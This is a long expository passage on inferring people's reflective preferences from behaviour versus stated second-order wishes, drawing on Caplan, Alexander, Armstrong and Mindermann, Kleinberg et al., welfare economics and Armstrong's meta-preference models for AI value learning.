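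Caplan could reply that ordinary incentives work too, and quickly. His 2019 post treats "I'm divorcing you unless you stop drinking right now" as a viable threat, but the same threat to a diabetic as silly. But a reader named Julia, who had worked in a psychiatric hospital, recalled a doctor telling a depressed patient that they could leave once they could hold a conversation without crying. The patient badly wanted to leave and still needed several more days. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some symptoms respond slowly even to a strong incentive.

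For the question of what people want on reflection, Alexander's most important reply concerns desires that feel alien. His 2020 essay imagines a machine that gives Caplan an urge to slap himself in the face by beaming it into his head. Caplan could resist in theory but never manages to. He doesn't enjoy the slapping or think it reasonable, and he loses his job and his friends because of it. Alexander calls such unendorsed desires urges and endorsed ones goals, and objects to using the word "preference" for both. Psychiatrists make a similar distinction between ego-dystonic desires, which a person experiences as foreign, and ego-syntonic ones, which the person is content to have.

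It is very hard to believe that the man with the machine in his head wants, on reflection, to slap himself, so frequent, resistible behaviour is not enough to establish a reflective preference. But the example is convincing partly because Alexander stipulates that the urge brings no enjoyment and comes from a machine. He admits that real cases are less clear. Gay people in a traditional religious community, or someone of normal weight who gets hungry but wants to be as thin as a supermodel, may also have strong desires they don't endorse. Alexander later conceded that a religious man in the 1950s who longs to be straight doesn't seem very different from someone whose depression has a hormonal cause, and argued that calling either condition a disease is partly a value judgment. People can feel that a desire is foreign because it is, or because they were brought up to be ashamed of it.

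Caplan also points out in the 2006 paper that the idea of inner division doesn't fit the hard-core addict whose only wish is to be left alone. Alexander replied that most people with addictions do want to be rid of them, or at least of their worst effects. Caplan also remarked that if divided selves mattered much in practice, stickK, a website where people stake money on keeping their commitments, would be a tech giant "rather than a rounding error".

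Alexander accuses Caplan of behaviourism, the doctrine that only outward behaviour counts. In an undated Econlib post answering the economist Tyler Cowen, Caplan wrote that the real behaviourists are believers in mental illness who can't imagine that people do weird things because they genuinely want to. He is right that odd behaviour can be sincere, but it is hard to establish that someone genuinely wants an odd thing without listening to them. Caplan's 2006 paper itself quotes Deirdre McCloskey's memoir of her gender transition as evidence that she simply preferred to be a woman. If her account of her own motives is evidence, so is the regretful drinker's, unless there is some particular reason to distrust it.

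### Revealed preferences as a target for AI

The same dispute arises when engineers decide what an AI system should learn from. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, considers a system that learns what to help people with from their behaviour, as the machine in an assistance game does. He grants that this approach has advantages, because the data are available, economists have studied the method thoroughly, and the system can respond in real time without waiting for instructions.

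His practical objection is that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Two hours on the feed would be the best choice for someone who loves the feed, dreads going to bed, or misses friends abroad. An observer can't tell which explanation is right without an assumption about how rational people are. Choices also reveal little about what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies, where mistakes could be most serious.

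Gabriel then asks why revealed preferences should have any authority even if a system could infer them perfectly. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or discounting the future too steeply. They have preferences about how other people live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little.

These objections are reasons not to let behaviour settle what a person wants, but behaviour can still be evidence of it. Several of them also apply to endorsement. A person who has adapted to a narrow life may sincerely approve of wanting so little, and a malicious person may be proud of their malice. Gabriel also considers the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, and notes that a fully informed person could still want to harm themselves or others. Preferences about other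 people's lives are a separate difficulty, because someone could hold them after any amount of reflection. This difficulty is a reason to limit what an AI system does for a person, but it doesn't settle what that person wants.

### What a response to incentives shows

Caplan's test shows whether a person could have acted otherwise, but not what they would want on reflection. In an example from the 2020 essay, Alexander assigns strengths to a woman's desires. She has looked forward to her child's wedding for years (100), but a migraine makes leaving her room feel unbearable (200), so she misses it. She would go if threatened with a gun, because her fear of death has a strength of 9,999. The same threat would also get her to a stranger's loud party that she never wanted to attend. Her going somewhere at gunpoint is therefore no evidence of whether she wants, on reflection, to be there.

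Smaller incentives are more informative, because they measure how strong a desire is. Alexander gives a second example, of an alcoholic who wants throughout to stay sober for his family:

| What changes | Pull of sobriety | Pull of drink | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| Takes the drug naltrexone and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| Sees a therapist, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
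| Stakes $20,000 on a year's sobriety and reads a book on self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

The numbers are invented, and Alexander doesn't claim that human brains work exactly like this. But the example shows how a person's behaviour can change twice while his view of what he wants stays the same. An observer who inferred his preferences from his drinking would conclude that he came to prefer sobriety and later changed his mind. The boss's threat moves him towards sobriety, but it would do the same for someone who loved drinking and had no regrets.

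The payment studies that Caplan cites are a problem for his own reading. If heavy users will stop for a moderate sum, the drug seems to be worth less to them than that sum. Yet he says that people with such strong tastes willingly risk family and career for the drug, and hardly anyone values their family at less than a moderate sum. The likely explanation is that a payment is certain and arrives soon, while a marriage breaks down slowly and might survive one more night of drug use. In that case, users' choices depend heavily on how soon and how certain the consequences are, and don't reveal one stable ranking of drugs, money and family. The response to payment is good evidence that users can stop, but it gives little reason to doubt one who says "I wish I didn't want to".

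## The view that behaviour and second-order statements are both fallible evidence

On this view, the scroller's two hours and the scroller's wish are both evidence of what they would want on reflection, and neither automatically outweighs the other. People act out of habit and tiredness, and they say things out of guilt or politeness. An observer should find out how often each kind of evidence misleads and weight it accordingly. Doctors do something similar when they suspect a patient drinks too much. They ask about it, knowing many patients understate their drinking, and order a blood test, knowing other conditions can cause an abnormal result. If the patient's answer and the test conflict, the doctor has to judge which error is more likely in this patient.

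In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues describe several ways in which behaviour misleads an algorithm that learns from it. People keep habits they no longer endorse; most smokers, for example, want to quit. Defaults also affect behaviour. Employees save more for retirement when deductions come automatically out of future raises than when deductions reduce their present income, so whether an algorithm inferred that people like saving would depend on which arrangement it was trained on. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones.

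But Morewedge and colleagues also reject replacing behaviour with what people say, because people often can't explain their preferences. Someone can know that they like the nachos better than the salad without knowing why. This is a particular problem for second-order statements, which often include an explanation, such as "I only scroll because I'm bored". Morewedge and colleagues recommend models that combine behaviour with what people say. To build one, we need to know how much we can learn from behaviour alone.

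### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we can learn almost nothing about what a person wants from their behaviour unless we assume something about their errors. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees the policy and must find a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

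The proof makes this task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows the entire policy and can predict everything the person will do. Even then, every reward function fits. Whatever R we pick, there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy, if only a planner that ignores R and outputs that policy regardless. Suppose the scroller picks up the phone at nine every evening and puts it down at eleven. Each of these pairs reproduces the behaviour perfectly:

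| Planner | Reward | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what they do |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what they do |
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |

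A more sensible pair combines a reward that favours one hour with a planner that gives too much weight to the next post. This pair also fits the behaviour, but no better than the others. Watching the scroller for another year wouldn't help, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that this doesn't pick out the sensible pair. Given a program for any pair that fits, we can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few short instructions then turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so those pairs are never much longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible pair also gives a pair of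 about the same length. Under this reversed pair, the person behaves identically but wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that the sensible pair is probably longer than the silly ones, since it has to include the exact size of every bias. Irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full description would have to include this difference. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could always invent a language in which the sensible pair has a very short description.

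As a result, whatever a machine designed to help does, some reward function compatible with everything it has observed makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People work out what their friends want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody could have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone.

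### What a statement adds

One of their examples suggests why a person's own account might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, have judged from his manner that his hand is even better, and hope to flatter him by losing a large sum. Her call fits both explanations, though the rewards are exact opposites. It would help to know whether she was thinking about the odds or about Bob's face. A second-order statement is a person's report on this kind of process in their own mind.

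Making a statement is also behaviour. If we add "I wish I didn't enjoy it so much" to the scroller's policy, all three pairs in the table still fit once we adjust them to the longer policy. The rational planner's reward, for example, now includes a point for saying the sentence. The statement helps only if we assume that people's words are connected to their wants differently from the rest of their behaviour. A fairly weak assumption is enough, namely that people are more likely to say they wish they wanted less if they would in fact want less on reflection. The reversed twin is then no longer equally good, because a person who wanted the opposite would be less likely to say the same thing.

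But we can't infer this assumption from the scroller's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn against just adopting people's own view of how rational they are. People's assessments of their own values change even with the order of the questions. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A separate planner, in effect, turns people's values into statements, and an observer has to make assumptions about that planner too.

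### Why longer use can mean more value or more compulsion

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, replace the unknown planner with a specific one. In their model a user has an impulsive part, called system 1, and a thoughtful, forward-looking part, called system 2. The platform in the model wants only to make users better off, so its mistakes come from misreading them and not from greed. A visit goes as follows:

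1. System 2 decides whether to open the app, taking into account that it may not be able to leave when it wants to.
2. Each item costs the user W, the value of spending that time on something else. While system 2 is still interested, an item also brings an average value of v̄.
3. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, further items bring it nothing.
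4. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay, and leaves if it has had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues call q the span of the content and p its moreishness, the quality that makes someone reach for another potato chip. The expected number of items, T, is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term is how long system 2 wants to stay, and the second is how long system 1 keeps the user there afterwards. The expected benefit to system 2, after subtracting the cost of its time, is

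S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 gains v̄ − W per item while it wants to stay, and loses W per item during the extra time. If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

To see the problem for the platform, let W = 1 and v̄ = 3, and compare two ways of making sessions longer:

| Change to the feed | q | p | Expected items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
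| Interest lasts longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Items are more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 19, but one nearly doubles the benefit to the user and the other nearly halves it. A platform that records only session length can't tell which has happened. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, the benefit falls to zero when the session reaches 30 items, and the user quits if it goes slightly further. The platform would see use rise steadily and then stop suddenly, which is how some of the heaviest users of social media do leave.

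Items that are hard to resist may also be better, so moreishness isn't always bad. If raising p from 0 to 0.68 also raised v̄ from 3 to 3.68, the benefit would rise from 20 to about 25. Long use isn't always good either, even when system 1 plays no part. A user may sit through a long series of instructional videos because nobody has offered them a short one.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend and comparing the answer with how long they do spend. Suppose each item takes our scroller a minute. They want 60 items and consume 120, so the two terms of T are 60 each, and the benefit is

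S = 60(v̄ − W) − 60W = 60(v̄ − 2W).

The scroller keeps opening the app, and in this model system 2 makes that decision, so the visit as a whole must be worth making and v̄ must be at least 2W. The scroller would therefore rather have one hour than two, but two rather than none. We could not have learned this from the behaviour or the statement alone. This inference assumes that the scroller thought about whether to open the app, but a link from a friend can put someone in front of the feed before they have decided anything.

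The model also shows that "I wish I didn't enjoy it so much" is ambiguous. Other things being equal, system 2 would always be better off with a less moreish feed but worse off with a less valuable one. The wish therefore makes sense in the model only if "enjoy" means something like "find it hard to stop". If the scroller really wants less pleasure from the feed, the two-system model leaves something out.

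Some behaviour is better evidence than session length. If the app suggests a break, a user who is still interested will probably carry on, while a user kept there only by system 1 will probably leave. Frequent departures at the break are therefore a sign of moreish content. If more and more users add breaks to their own feeds while the platform is increasing engagement, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off.

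### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Suppose an observer knows that the scroller spends two hours on the feed and says "I wish I didn't enjoy it so much". Let L be the hypothesis that the scroller would want less on reflection, and C the hypothesis that they would be content with two hours. Write B for the behaviour and S for the statement, which has nothing to do with the S in the last model. By Bayes' theorem,

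P(L | B, S) ∝ P(L) × P(B | L) × P(S | L),

and the same holds with C in place of L. The first factor on the right is the prior, or how probable the hypothesis was before we had any evidence. The other two are likelihoods, which give the probability that a person who would want less on reflection would nonetheless scroll for two hours, and the probability that such a person would express the wish. To get the final probabilities, we work out the product for each hypothesis and divide by the sum of the two products.

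Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Would want less | Content with two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scrolls for two hours | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expresses the wish | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The probability that the scroller would want less is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 0.57. Based on the behaviour alone, it would have been 0.40, so the wish narrowly changes which hypothesis is more likely.

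Suppose we learn that contented people express this wish 70% of the time, not 40%. The product for the contented hypothesis rises to 0.315, and the probability that the scroller would want less falls to 0.43. This is a numerical example of the earlier point about complaints that nearly everybody makes.

Suppose we start again from a probability of 0.57 that the scroller would want less, and offer them a lock that closes the app after an hour and can't be undone until morning. Suppose also that half of the people who would want less accept it, compared with a tenth of contented people. If the scroller accepts, the probability rises to 0.87. If they refuse, it falls to 0.43. Refusing is weaker evidence than accepting, because on these numbers half of the people who would want less also refuse. Field estimates of self-control problems could replace some of these guesses.

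In the introduction to the assistance game, the machine had several imperfect signals of the reward parameter θ but no account of how reliable they were. The likelihoods provide that account. A machine could apply the same formula to many possible values of θ instead of two hypotheses.

This multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. For example, it assumes that contented people who scroll for two hours are no more likely to complain than contented people who scroll for ten minutes. The two-hour scrollers probably are more likely to complain, because they have more to complain about. We should therefore use the rate of complaint among contented people who scroll for two hours, and if this is 70%, the result is 0.43 again.

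Accepting the lock may not be independent of the wish either. Some contented people may feel pressure to cut down, which makes them both complain and accept locks. Suppose that every contented person who accepts the lock also complains. Since 10% of contented people accept and 40% complain, a quarter of the contented complainers accept. If nothing changes for people who would want less, the scroller's acceptance brings the probability to 0.73 instead of 0.87. An observer who treats the complaint and the acceptance as independent evidence, when the same pressure caused both, will be too confident.

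### Second-order data in welfare economics

Welfare economists have a related problem because they usually judge what is good for people by what people choose, and people choose differently in different circumstances. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2007 and 2009 to rely only on choices that never conflict. On their criterion, x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This avoids any claim about the person's true preferences, but it often leaves options unranked. If the scroller stops after one hour on some evenings and after two on others, the criterion ranks neither above the other. We are likely to find more of these conflicts as we observe more choices.

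Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices that other evidence makes suspect, such as inattentive ones. In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, Ferreira proposes using second-order data to identify such choices, counting a choice as a mistake if the person would have wanted themselves to choose something else. Ferreira's examples include a man who hurts somebody when provoked and wishes he had stayed calm, and a buyer who values frugality but buys an expensive phone because of a beautiful advertisement.

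The effect depends on the pattern of choices. If the scroller sometimes stops after one hour and sometimes after two, and disowns only the two-hour evenings, then discarding those evenings leaves one hour ranked above two. If the scroller always goes on for two hours and disowns every evening, no choices are left to show that two hours is better, and we can't rank one hour higher because the scroller has never chosen it. In this system a second-order statement can cancel a choice but can't replace it, so statements have less power than they would under lexical priority.

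The proposal would be pointless if people's choices and second-order preferences nearly always matched. Ferreira cites a 2012 experiment in which Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people about hypothetical choices, such as a job that pays less but allows more sleep. Each person said which option they thought they would choose, then which they would want themselves to choose. The answers conflicted in 28% of cases. The true rate may be higher, because some people probably answered the first question with the choice they would like to make.

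*Which choices merit deference?* (Ferreira, 2023) develops a simpler measure based on confirmed choices, which are those that people say they would want themselves to repeat at the time of the evaluation. Ferreira argues that they are a more reliable guide to welfare than choices that stay the same across contexts or choices made for reasons. The measure requires both an action and a later judgment, so a passing impulse or an idle wish isn't enough.

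Robert Sugden, an economist who thinks policy should give people opportunities without trying to work out their preferences, objected in 2004 to using second-order preferences at all. He argued that they move authority away from people's daily decisions to a supposed higher moral self, and could justify taking options away. Ferreira replies with the case of Elizabeth, who smokes and would like to stop. Banning cigarettes would override her choices, but offering her free appointments with a specialist would give her an option she can ignore. This is a good reply for policies that only add options, but it is less helpful when a feed has to show the scroller something next and every design favours one preference over another.

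Sugden also pointed out that preferences can shift with trivial changes of context. Second-order preferences probably do this too. Ferreira mentions research on a focusing illusion, in which students in the Midwest and in California reported similar happiness, but both groups expected Californians to be happier, apparently because the comparison made them think about the weather. Likewise, someone asked about their scrolling may exaggerate how much it matters to them because they are thinking about it. On the view that both sources are fallible, this is a reason to give the answer less weight and to ask more than once, in different ways.

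### Who decides what counts as an error

The main objection to this approach is that the error model contains a value judgement. We assumed that a person who would want to scroll less on reflection still scrolls for two hours on 60% of evenings, and we treated those evenings as errors. A critic can say that we have already favoured what the person wants on reflection over what they want while scrolling, and that the arithmetic only hides this.

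Kleinberg and colleagues openly make such a choice. They note that we could describe their user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and then they treat only system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Somebody who sided with system 1 could keep the same model of behaviour and the same session lengths, but would count the last hour as a success and see system 2 as an obstacle to enjoyment.

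Economists often describe impatience by multiplying all future benefits by a factor β, and treat any β below 1 as a bias to remove. Ferreira discusses an example by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a person can have 1, 0 and 11 units of benefit in three successive periods, or 2, 3 and 0. Suppose β is 0.12, with no other discounting. In the first period, the person values the options at 1 + 0.12 × 11 = 2.32 and 2 + 0.12 × 3 = 2.36, and so slightly prefers the second. In the second period, they value the options at 1.32 and 3, and strongly prefer the second. If we "correct" the bias by setting β to 1, the totals are 12 and 5, and we conclude that the first option is better, even though the person prefers the second in both periods in which they have to weigh present against future benefits.

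Ferreira proposes asking people how they feel about their impatience, and treating it as a bias to correct only if they regret it, not if they are glad to live for today. This is better than applying the same correction to everyone, and the economist no longer decides what counts as a mistake. But it relies on second-order statements to settle which behaviour is mistaken, when the reliability of those statements is also in question. Letting people choose the weights themselves defers to them even more, but has the same problem.

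A defender can also reply that every view assumes some error model. Suppose we think that people almost always do what they would want on reflection, and that only 5% of people who would want to scroll less still scroll for two hours. With the other numbers as before, the probability that the scroller would want less is 0.10, so we are close to treating behaviour as showing the preference. If we think instead that contented people express the wish only 1% of the time, the probability is 0.98, and we should believe the stated wish almost regardless of behaviour. Views that rank one source above the other need error rates roughly this extreme, unless they hold that the favoured source constitutes the reflective preference and so can't be wrong about it, which would also be a value judgement.

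This reply shows that the objection applies to everyone, but it doesn't establish which error rates are right. That question is partly factual. Once we decide that the target is people's reflective preferences, we can investigate how often they scroll for two hours when, on reflection, they would want to scroll for one. We could give them information, time and quiet, and see what they conclude. But somebody has to decide when the thinking has gone well enough to count, and people who distrust cool reflection may reject the test.

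In some cases hardly anyone would dispute the judgement. Ferreira repeats an example from Bernheim and Rangel about American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by a car from the right. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. The scroller's case is more open to dispute, so it is worth checking how far the conclusion depends on the disputed numbers. Before the offer of a lock, the scroller probably wants to scroll less only if fewer than 53% of contented people express the same wish. Once the scroller has accepted the lock, the probability would still be 0.73 even if every contented person expressed that wish, provided a tenth of them would accept the lock.

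## The view that people's own meta-preferences should set the weights

Anyone who estimates how much the scroller's wish should count against two hours on the feed relies partly on their own values. Letting the scroller decide reduces that reliance. Two people may have the same habit and the same wish to enjoy the feed less, but disagree about what should happen when these conflict. One says, "Hold me to what I planned at breakfast." The other says, "My plans are always too strict, so let me enjoy my evenings." If people's own meta-preferences should set the weights, an observer should conclude that the first person wants one hour on the feed and the second wants two.

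The view is attractive because it leaves the value judgement to the person concerned. It also doesn't always rank what people endorse above what they do, since some people will want the opposite. But meta-preferences are preferences too, and when they are weak or contradictory, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't show what a person wants, has proposed two detailed models of how this might work, and they can give different answers about the same person.

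### Counting only the biases a person disowns

Armstrong had set out the earlier model by 2016, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. It is meant for people who don't fit the assistance game's assumption that they know what they want, such as a scroller who says "one hour" and scrolls for two. The game's design doesn't specify whether the machine should go by the behaviour or the statement. Armstrong adds that many human failings don't look like true preferences plus random noise. For example, people procrastinate when they would rather work, and some are prejudiced without wanting to be.

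His solution starts from behaviour and corrects it:

R = R_b + B,

where R_b is the reward function we would infer by taking behaviour at face value, and B is a correction for bias. The person's higher-order preferences alone determine B. If the scroller doesn't object to any of the influences on their evening, B is zero and they want two hours, however strange that seems to an observer. If they object to the way each post pulls them on to the next, B removes whatever that pull adds to the apparent value of the second hour.

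People can disown a particular influence on their decisions, such as worry or prejudice, or want their decisions to have a property that those decisions lack, such as consistency over time. Armstrong doesn't sharply separate the two, since someone whose plans change between morning and evening could also say that they disown the influence of the time of day. Disowning can also correct errors that the machine introduces. Fitting one consistent reward function to inconsistent behaviour may require ridiculous explanations, and Armstrong imagines a person objecting to one of these by saying that the position of Venus has no effect on how they feel about cigarettes.

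When preferences of different orders conflict in this model, the higher-order preference always takes priority. Armstrong's reason for this is practical and doesn't depend on the philosophical case for lexical priority. He thinks a wish to stop procrastinating should count, but not if stopping would reduce imagination too much, and he didn't see how to weigh the two. So he lets a third-order preference for imagination override part of the second-order wish. He stops at the fourth order because an unlimited series might not converge on an answer.

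A higher-order preference can also justify a first-order one that would otherwise seem irrational. Armstrong gives the example of a polite guest offered three pieces of cake, who takes the second-largest so as not to seem greedy. If somebody else has already taken the largest piece, the guest takes the smaller of the remaining two. So the guest prefers the medium piece to the small one when the large piece is available, but prefers the small one when it isn't, even though they would never take the large piece. In most situations this pattern would be absurd, as in a joke Armstrong repeats about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry and, on hearing that there is also cherry, switches to blueberry.

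The guest has preferences of three orders:

1. First order: take the second-largest piece.
2. Second order: don't let options I won't choose affect my choice among the others.
3. Third order: where manners are concerned, follow the first preference in spite of the second.

Without the third-order preference, B would treat the guest's politeness as a bias and remove it. That preference cancels the correction, so the guest goes on taking the second-largest piece. Armstrong hopes that a machine could eventually come up with the cake example itself and work out that people would side with politeness.

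### Letting a person adjust the weights

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong gave preferences weights instead of letting one kind win automatically. The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison that a person makes in their own mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Armstrong stipulates that the machine should count these comparisons as preferences. His proof with Mindermann shows that some such assumption is necessary. Under his stipulation, the machine needs evidence about how people think as well as what they do, and Armstrong restricts the questions it may ask so that it doesn't influence the answers.

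Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The machine groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations and adds them up. Most meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. Others concern how preferences are combined, such as a wish to give one's ideals extra influence. Charlie Steiner, who also works on how machines could learn human values, describes the procedure in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. The machine starts at the highest level, updates its method, and moves down one level at a time until it has a utility function over whole histories of the world.

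To compare this with the earlier model, suppose that scrolling has a weight of 6 and reading a weight of 4, and that the scroller has a meta-preference against their taste for the feed:

| Meta-preference | Scrolling | Reading | Winner with weights | Winner under lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Scrolling | Scrolling |
| Weak: cuts scrolling by a fifth | 4.8 | 4 | Scrolling | Reading |
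| Strong: cuts scrolling by half | 3 | 4 | Reading | Reading |

The two models give different results for the person with the weak meta-preference, because under the weighting model reading outweighs scrolling only if the meta-preference reduces the weight on scrolling by more than a third. Armstrong gives a similar case, in which a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. He also lets a meta-preference reduce a weight to zero, so people who want a desire to count for nothing can still get the same result as under lexical priority.

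Preferences about the method can change the result again. Suppose the person with the weak meta-preference also thinks their ideals should count double. The cut becomes two fifths, scrolling falls to 3.6, and reading wins. Suppose the person with the strong meta-preference thinks guilt has too much influence on them and wants to halve its effect. The cut shrinks to a quarter, scrolling falls only to 4.5, and scrolling wins. An observer who knew the strength of their wishes but not their views on method would reach the wrong result for both people.

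*Synthesising divergent preferences* applies weights to a harder conflict, in population ethics. The person in its example gives some weight to total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being), some to equality, and some to particular examples they find compelling. Their one meta-preference is for simple models. The machine predicts that they would accept the logic of an argument they haven't met yet, that adding people with worthwhile lives can't make things worse. But it also predicts that they would recoil from the conclusion philosophers draw from it, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. A heavy weight on simplicity would presumably favour a theory without exceptions, even if it implies that conclusion, while a light weight would leave room for the person's examples.

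Armstrong doesn't claim that the result is what a person would want after ideal reflection. The process corrects factual mistakes but doesn't improve the person's values. If someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly believe it would make them happy and respected, the machine should steer them away, since they want happiness and respect. But a bigoted person gets a bigoted utility function unless they have meta-preferences against bigotry. A scroller who has never thought much about their evenings, and sees no need to, has few meta-preferences for the machine to use, so the synthesis will mostly follow their existing tastes, even if an afternoon's thought would have changed them.

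### Rules about rules

We can work from the top down if each meta-preference concerns only preferences below it, but people's meta-preferences needn't be so orderly. For example, someone might hold the rule "ignore all my simple rules", which is itself a simple rule. If we follow it, we have to ignore it, and then we have no reason to ignore the others.

A rule that only reduces weights may be less troublesome. Suppose a rule starts with a weight of 6 and divides the weight of every simple rule by one plus its own current weight, w. Since it applies to itself, we need

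w = 6/(1 + w),

which gives w = 2. The rule weakens itself to a third of its original strength and stays there. A rule that favours simple rules can be worse. If it starts with a weight of 2 and adds its current weight to every simple rule, including itself, it grows to 4, 8, 16 and so on without limit. Armstrong gives "I want a simple moral system" as an example of a preference that could reinforce itself in this way. He expects that theories of reasoning under logical uncertainty can deal with the outright paradoxes.

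Two meta-preferences can also refer to each other. The scroller, relaxed on Saturday, decides not to trust any rule they make when they feel guilty, then feels guilty on Sunday and decides not to trust any rule they make when relaxed. Whichever rule we apply first eliminates the other. Armstrong would order meta-preferences so that each refers only to those below it, but these two have an equal claim to be on top, and choosing which one goes there decides which rule survives.

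In practice, Armstrong is more worried by people's tendency to reject values because somebody has imposed them. If a machine tells the scroller that, on balance, they want to read, they may well disagree, even though they might have reached the same conclusion alone. In effect, they have a preference against whatever any such process produces. Armstrong suggests involving people in building the result, which could make them more willing to accept it.

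### Choosing the first method

Many people have no opinion about how their preferences should be combined. Someone may be sure that they scroll too much but have no idea whether their disapproval should multiply the weight given to scrolling or subtract from it. When people's values conflict unexpectedly, as when someone who trusts markets to solve everything starts to worry about global warming, they often seem to rely on feeling and on what people around them think. For anyone without an opinion, the designers' initial method determines the outcome. Armstrong grants that designers may be unable to avoid relying on their own judgement, because most people haven't thought deeply about the question.

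Even people with firm opinions need an initial method for combining them. If 60% of a club's members want to make decisions by simple majority and the rest want to require two thirds, a proposal to adopt simple majority passes under the first rule but fails under the second. The members' opinions alone therefore can't determine which rule to use for counting them.

Armstrong would apply the standard weighted method even to people's preferences about method, including preferences for a different one. If a person believes wholeheartedly in lexical priority, the machine would still weigh that belief against their others. He would let people determine more of the method if somebody found a way to do so that always reached an answer and didn't let some preferences gain weight through feedback on themselves.

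Adding up weighted preferences is also a substantive choice. For preferences about the kind of person one is, Armstrong considers using a smoothed version of the minimum instead of the sum. Suppose one evening scores 10 for enjoyment and 0 for being a person who reads, while another scores 4 for each. The first evening has the higher sum (10 against 8), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 0). Under the minimum, no amount of enjoyment makes up for completely neglecting the other preference. People's meta-preferences can alter these rules later, but Armstrong admits that how much weight they need to do this is somewhat arbitrary.

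Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much. An earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, defines the task as extracting a consistent reward function from one person's inconsistent values, and the standard for the result is adequacy. Any reasonable method should at least avoid disasters, partly because people strongly prefer to avoid them and the method includes those preferences too. But avoiding disasters is a much lower standard than finding out what someone wants on reflection. An evening with a book and an evening with the feed are both adequate, so a method could meet Armstrong's standard while recommending either.

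### Steiner's doubts

Steiner likes the agenda better than most proposals of its kind, but he thinks it contains too much hand design. Researchers in image recognition spent years on hand-designed features and on reasoning steps that people could follow. The models that eventually worked were much larger and had hardly any of these. Steiner suspects the same will happen in value learning.

His other objection is more damaging to the view that people should set their own weights. He says people often make claims about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. He thinks the scheme would work very well if people were reliable about the principles for combining their preferences, but they aren't. In the comments, a reader proposed a simpler approach, in which the machine would find several plausible interpretations of what a person wants, make up cases where those interpretations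 give different answers, and keep asking about such cases until one interpretation stood out. Steiner replied that people may answer hard questions with great certainty, and the machine could then mistake their guesses for strong evidence. He wants the machine to model the person and treat their preferences as part of the model, which would take us back to treating what people say as fallible evidence.

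Armstrong's agenda gives less weight to preferences about extreme and unfamiliar situations, where people's answers are least dependable. This partly answers Steiner, but it doesn't address bad rules for ordinary evenings. When another critic objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong said he would then give more weight to those people's preferences than to their meta-preferences. This is sensible, but it concedes a lot, because if designers decide whose meta-preferences are too bad to follow, people set their own weights only with the designers' approval.

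### Do people have rules for their own choices?

Steiner's doubt is partly about facts. If ordinary people have no opinions about how their preferences should fit together, or don't act on the ones they have, there is little for a machine to follow. The best evidence comes from experiments on gambles, because economists have stated exact rules for choosing between them. These rules concern consistency, so they resemble the polite guest's second-order preference more than the scroller's wish to enjoy the feed less.

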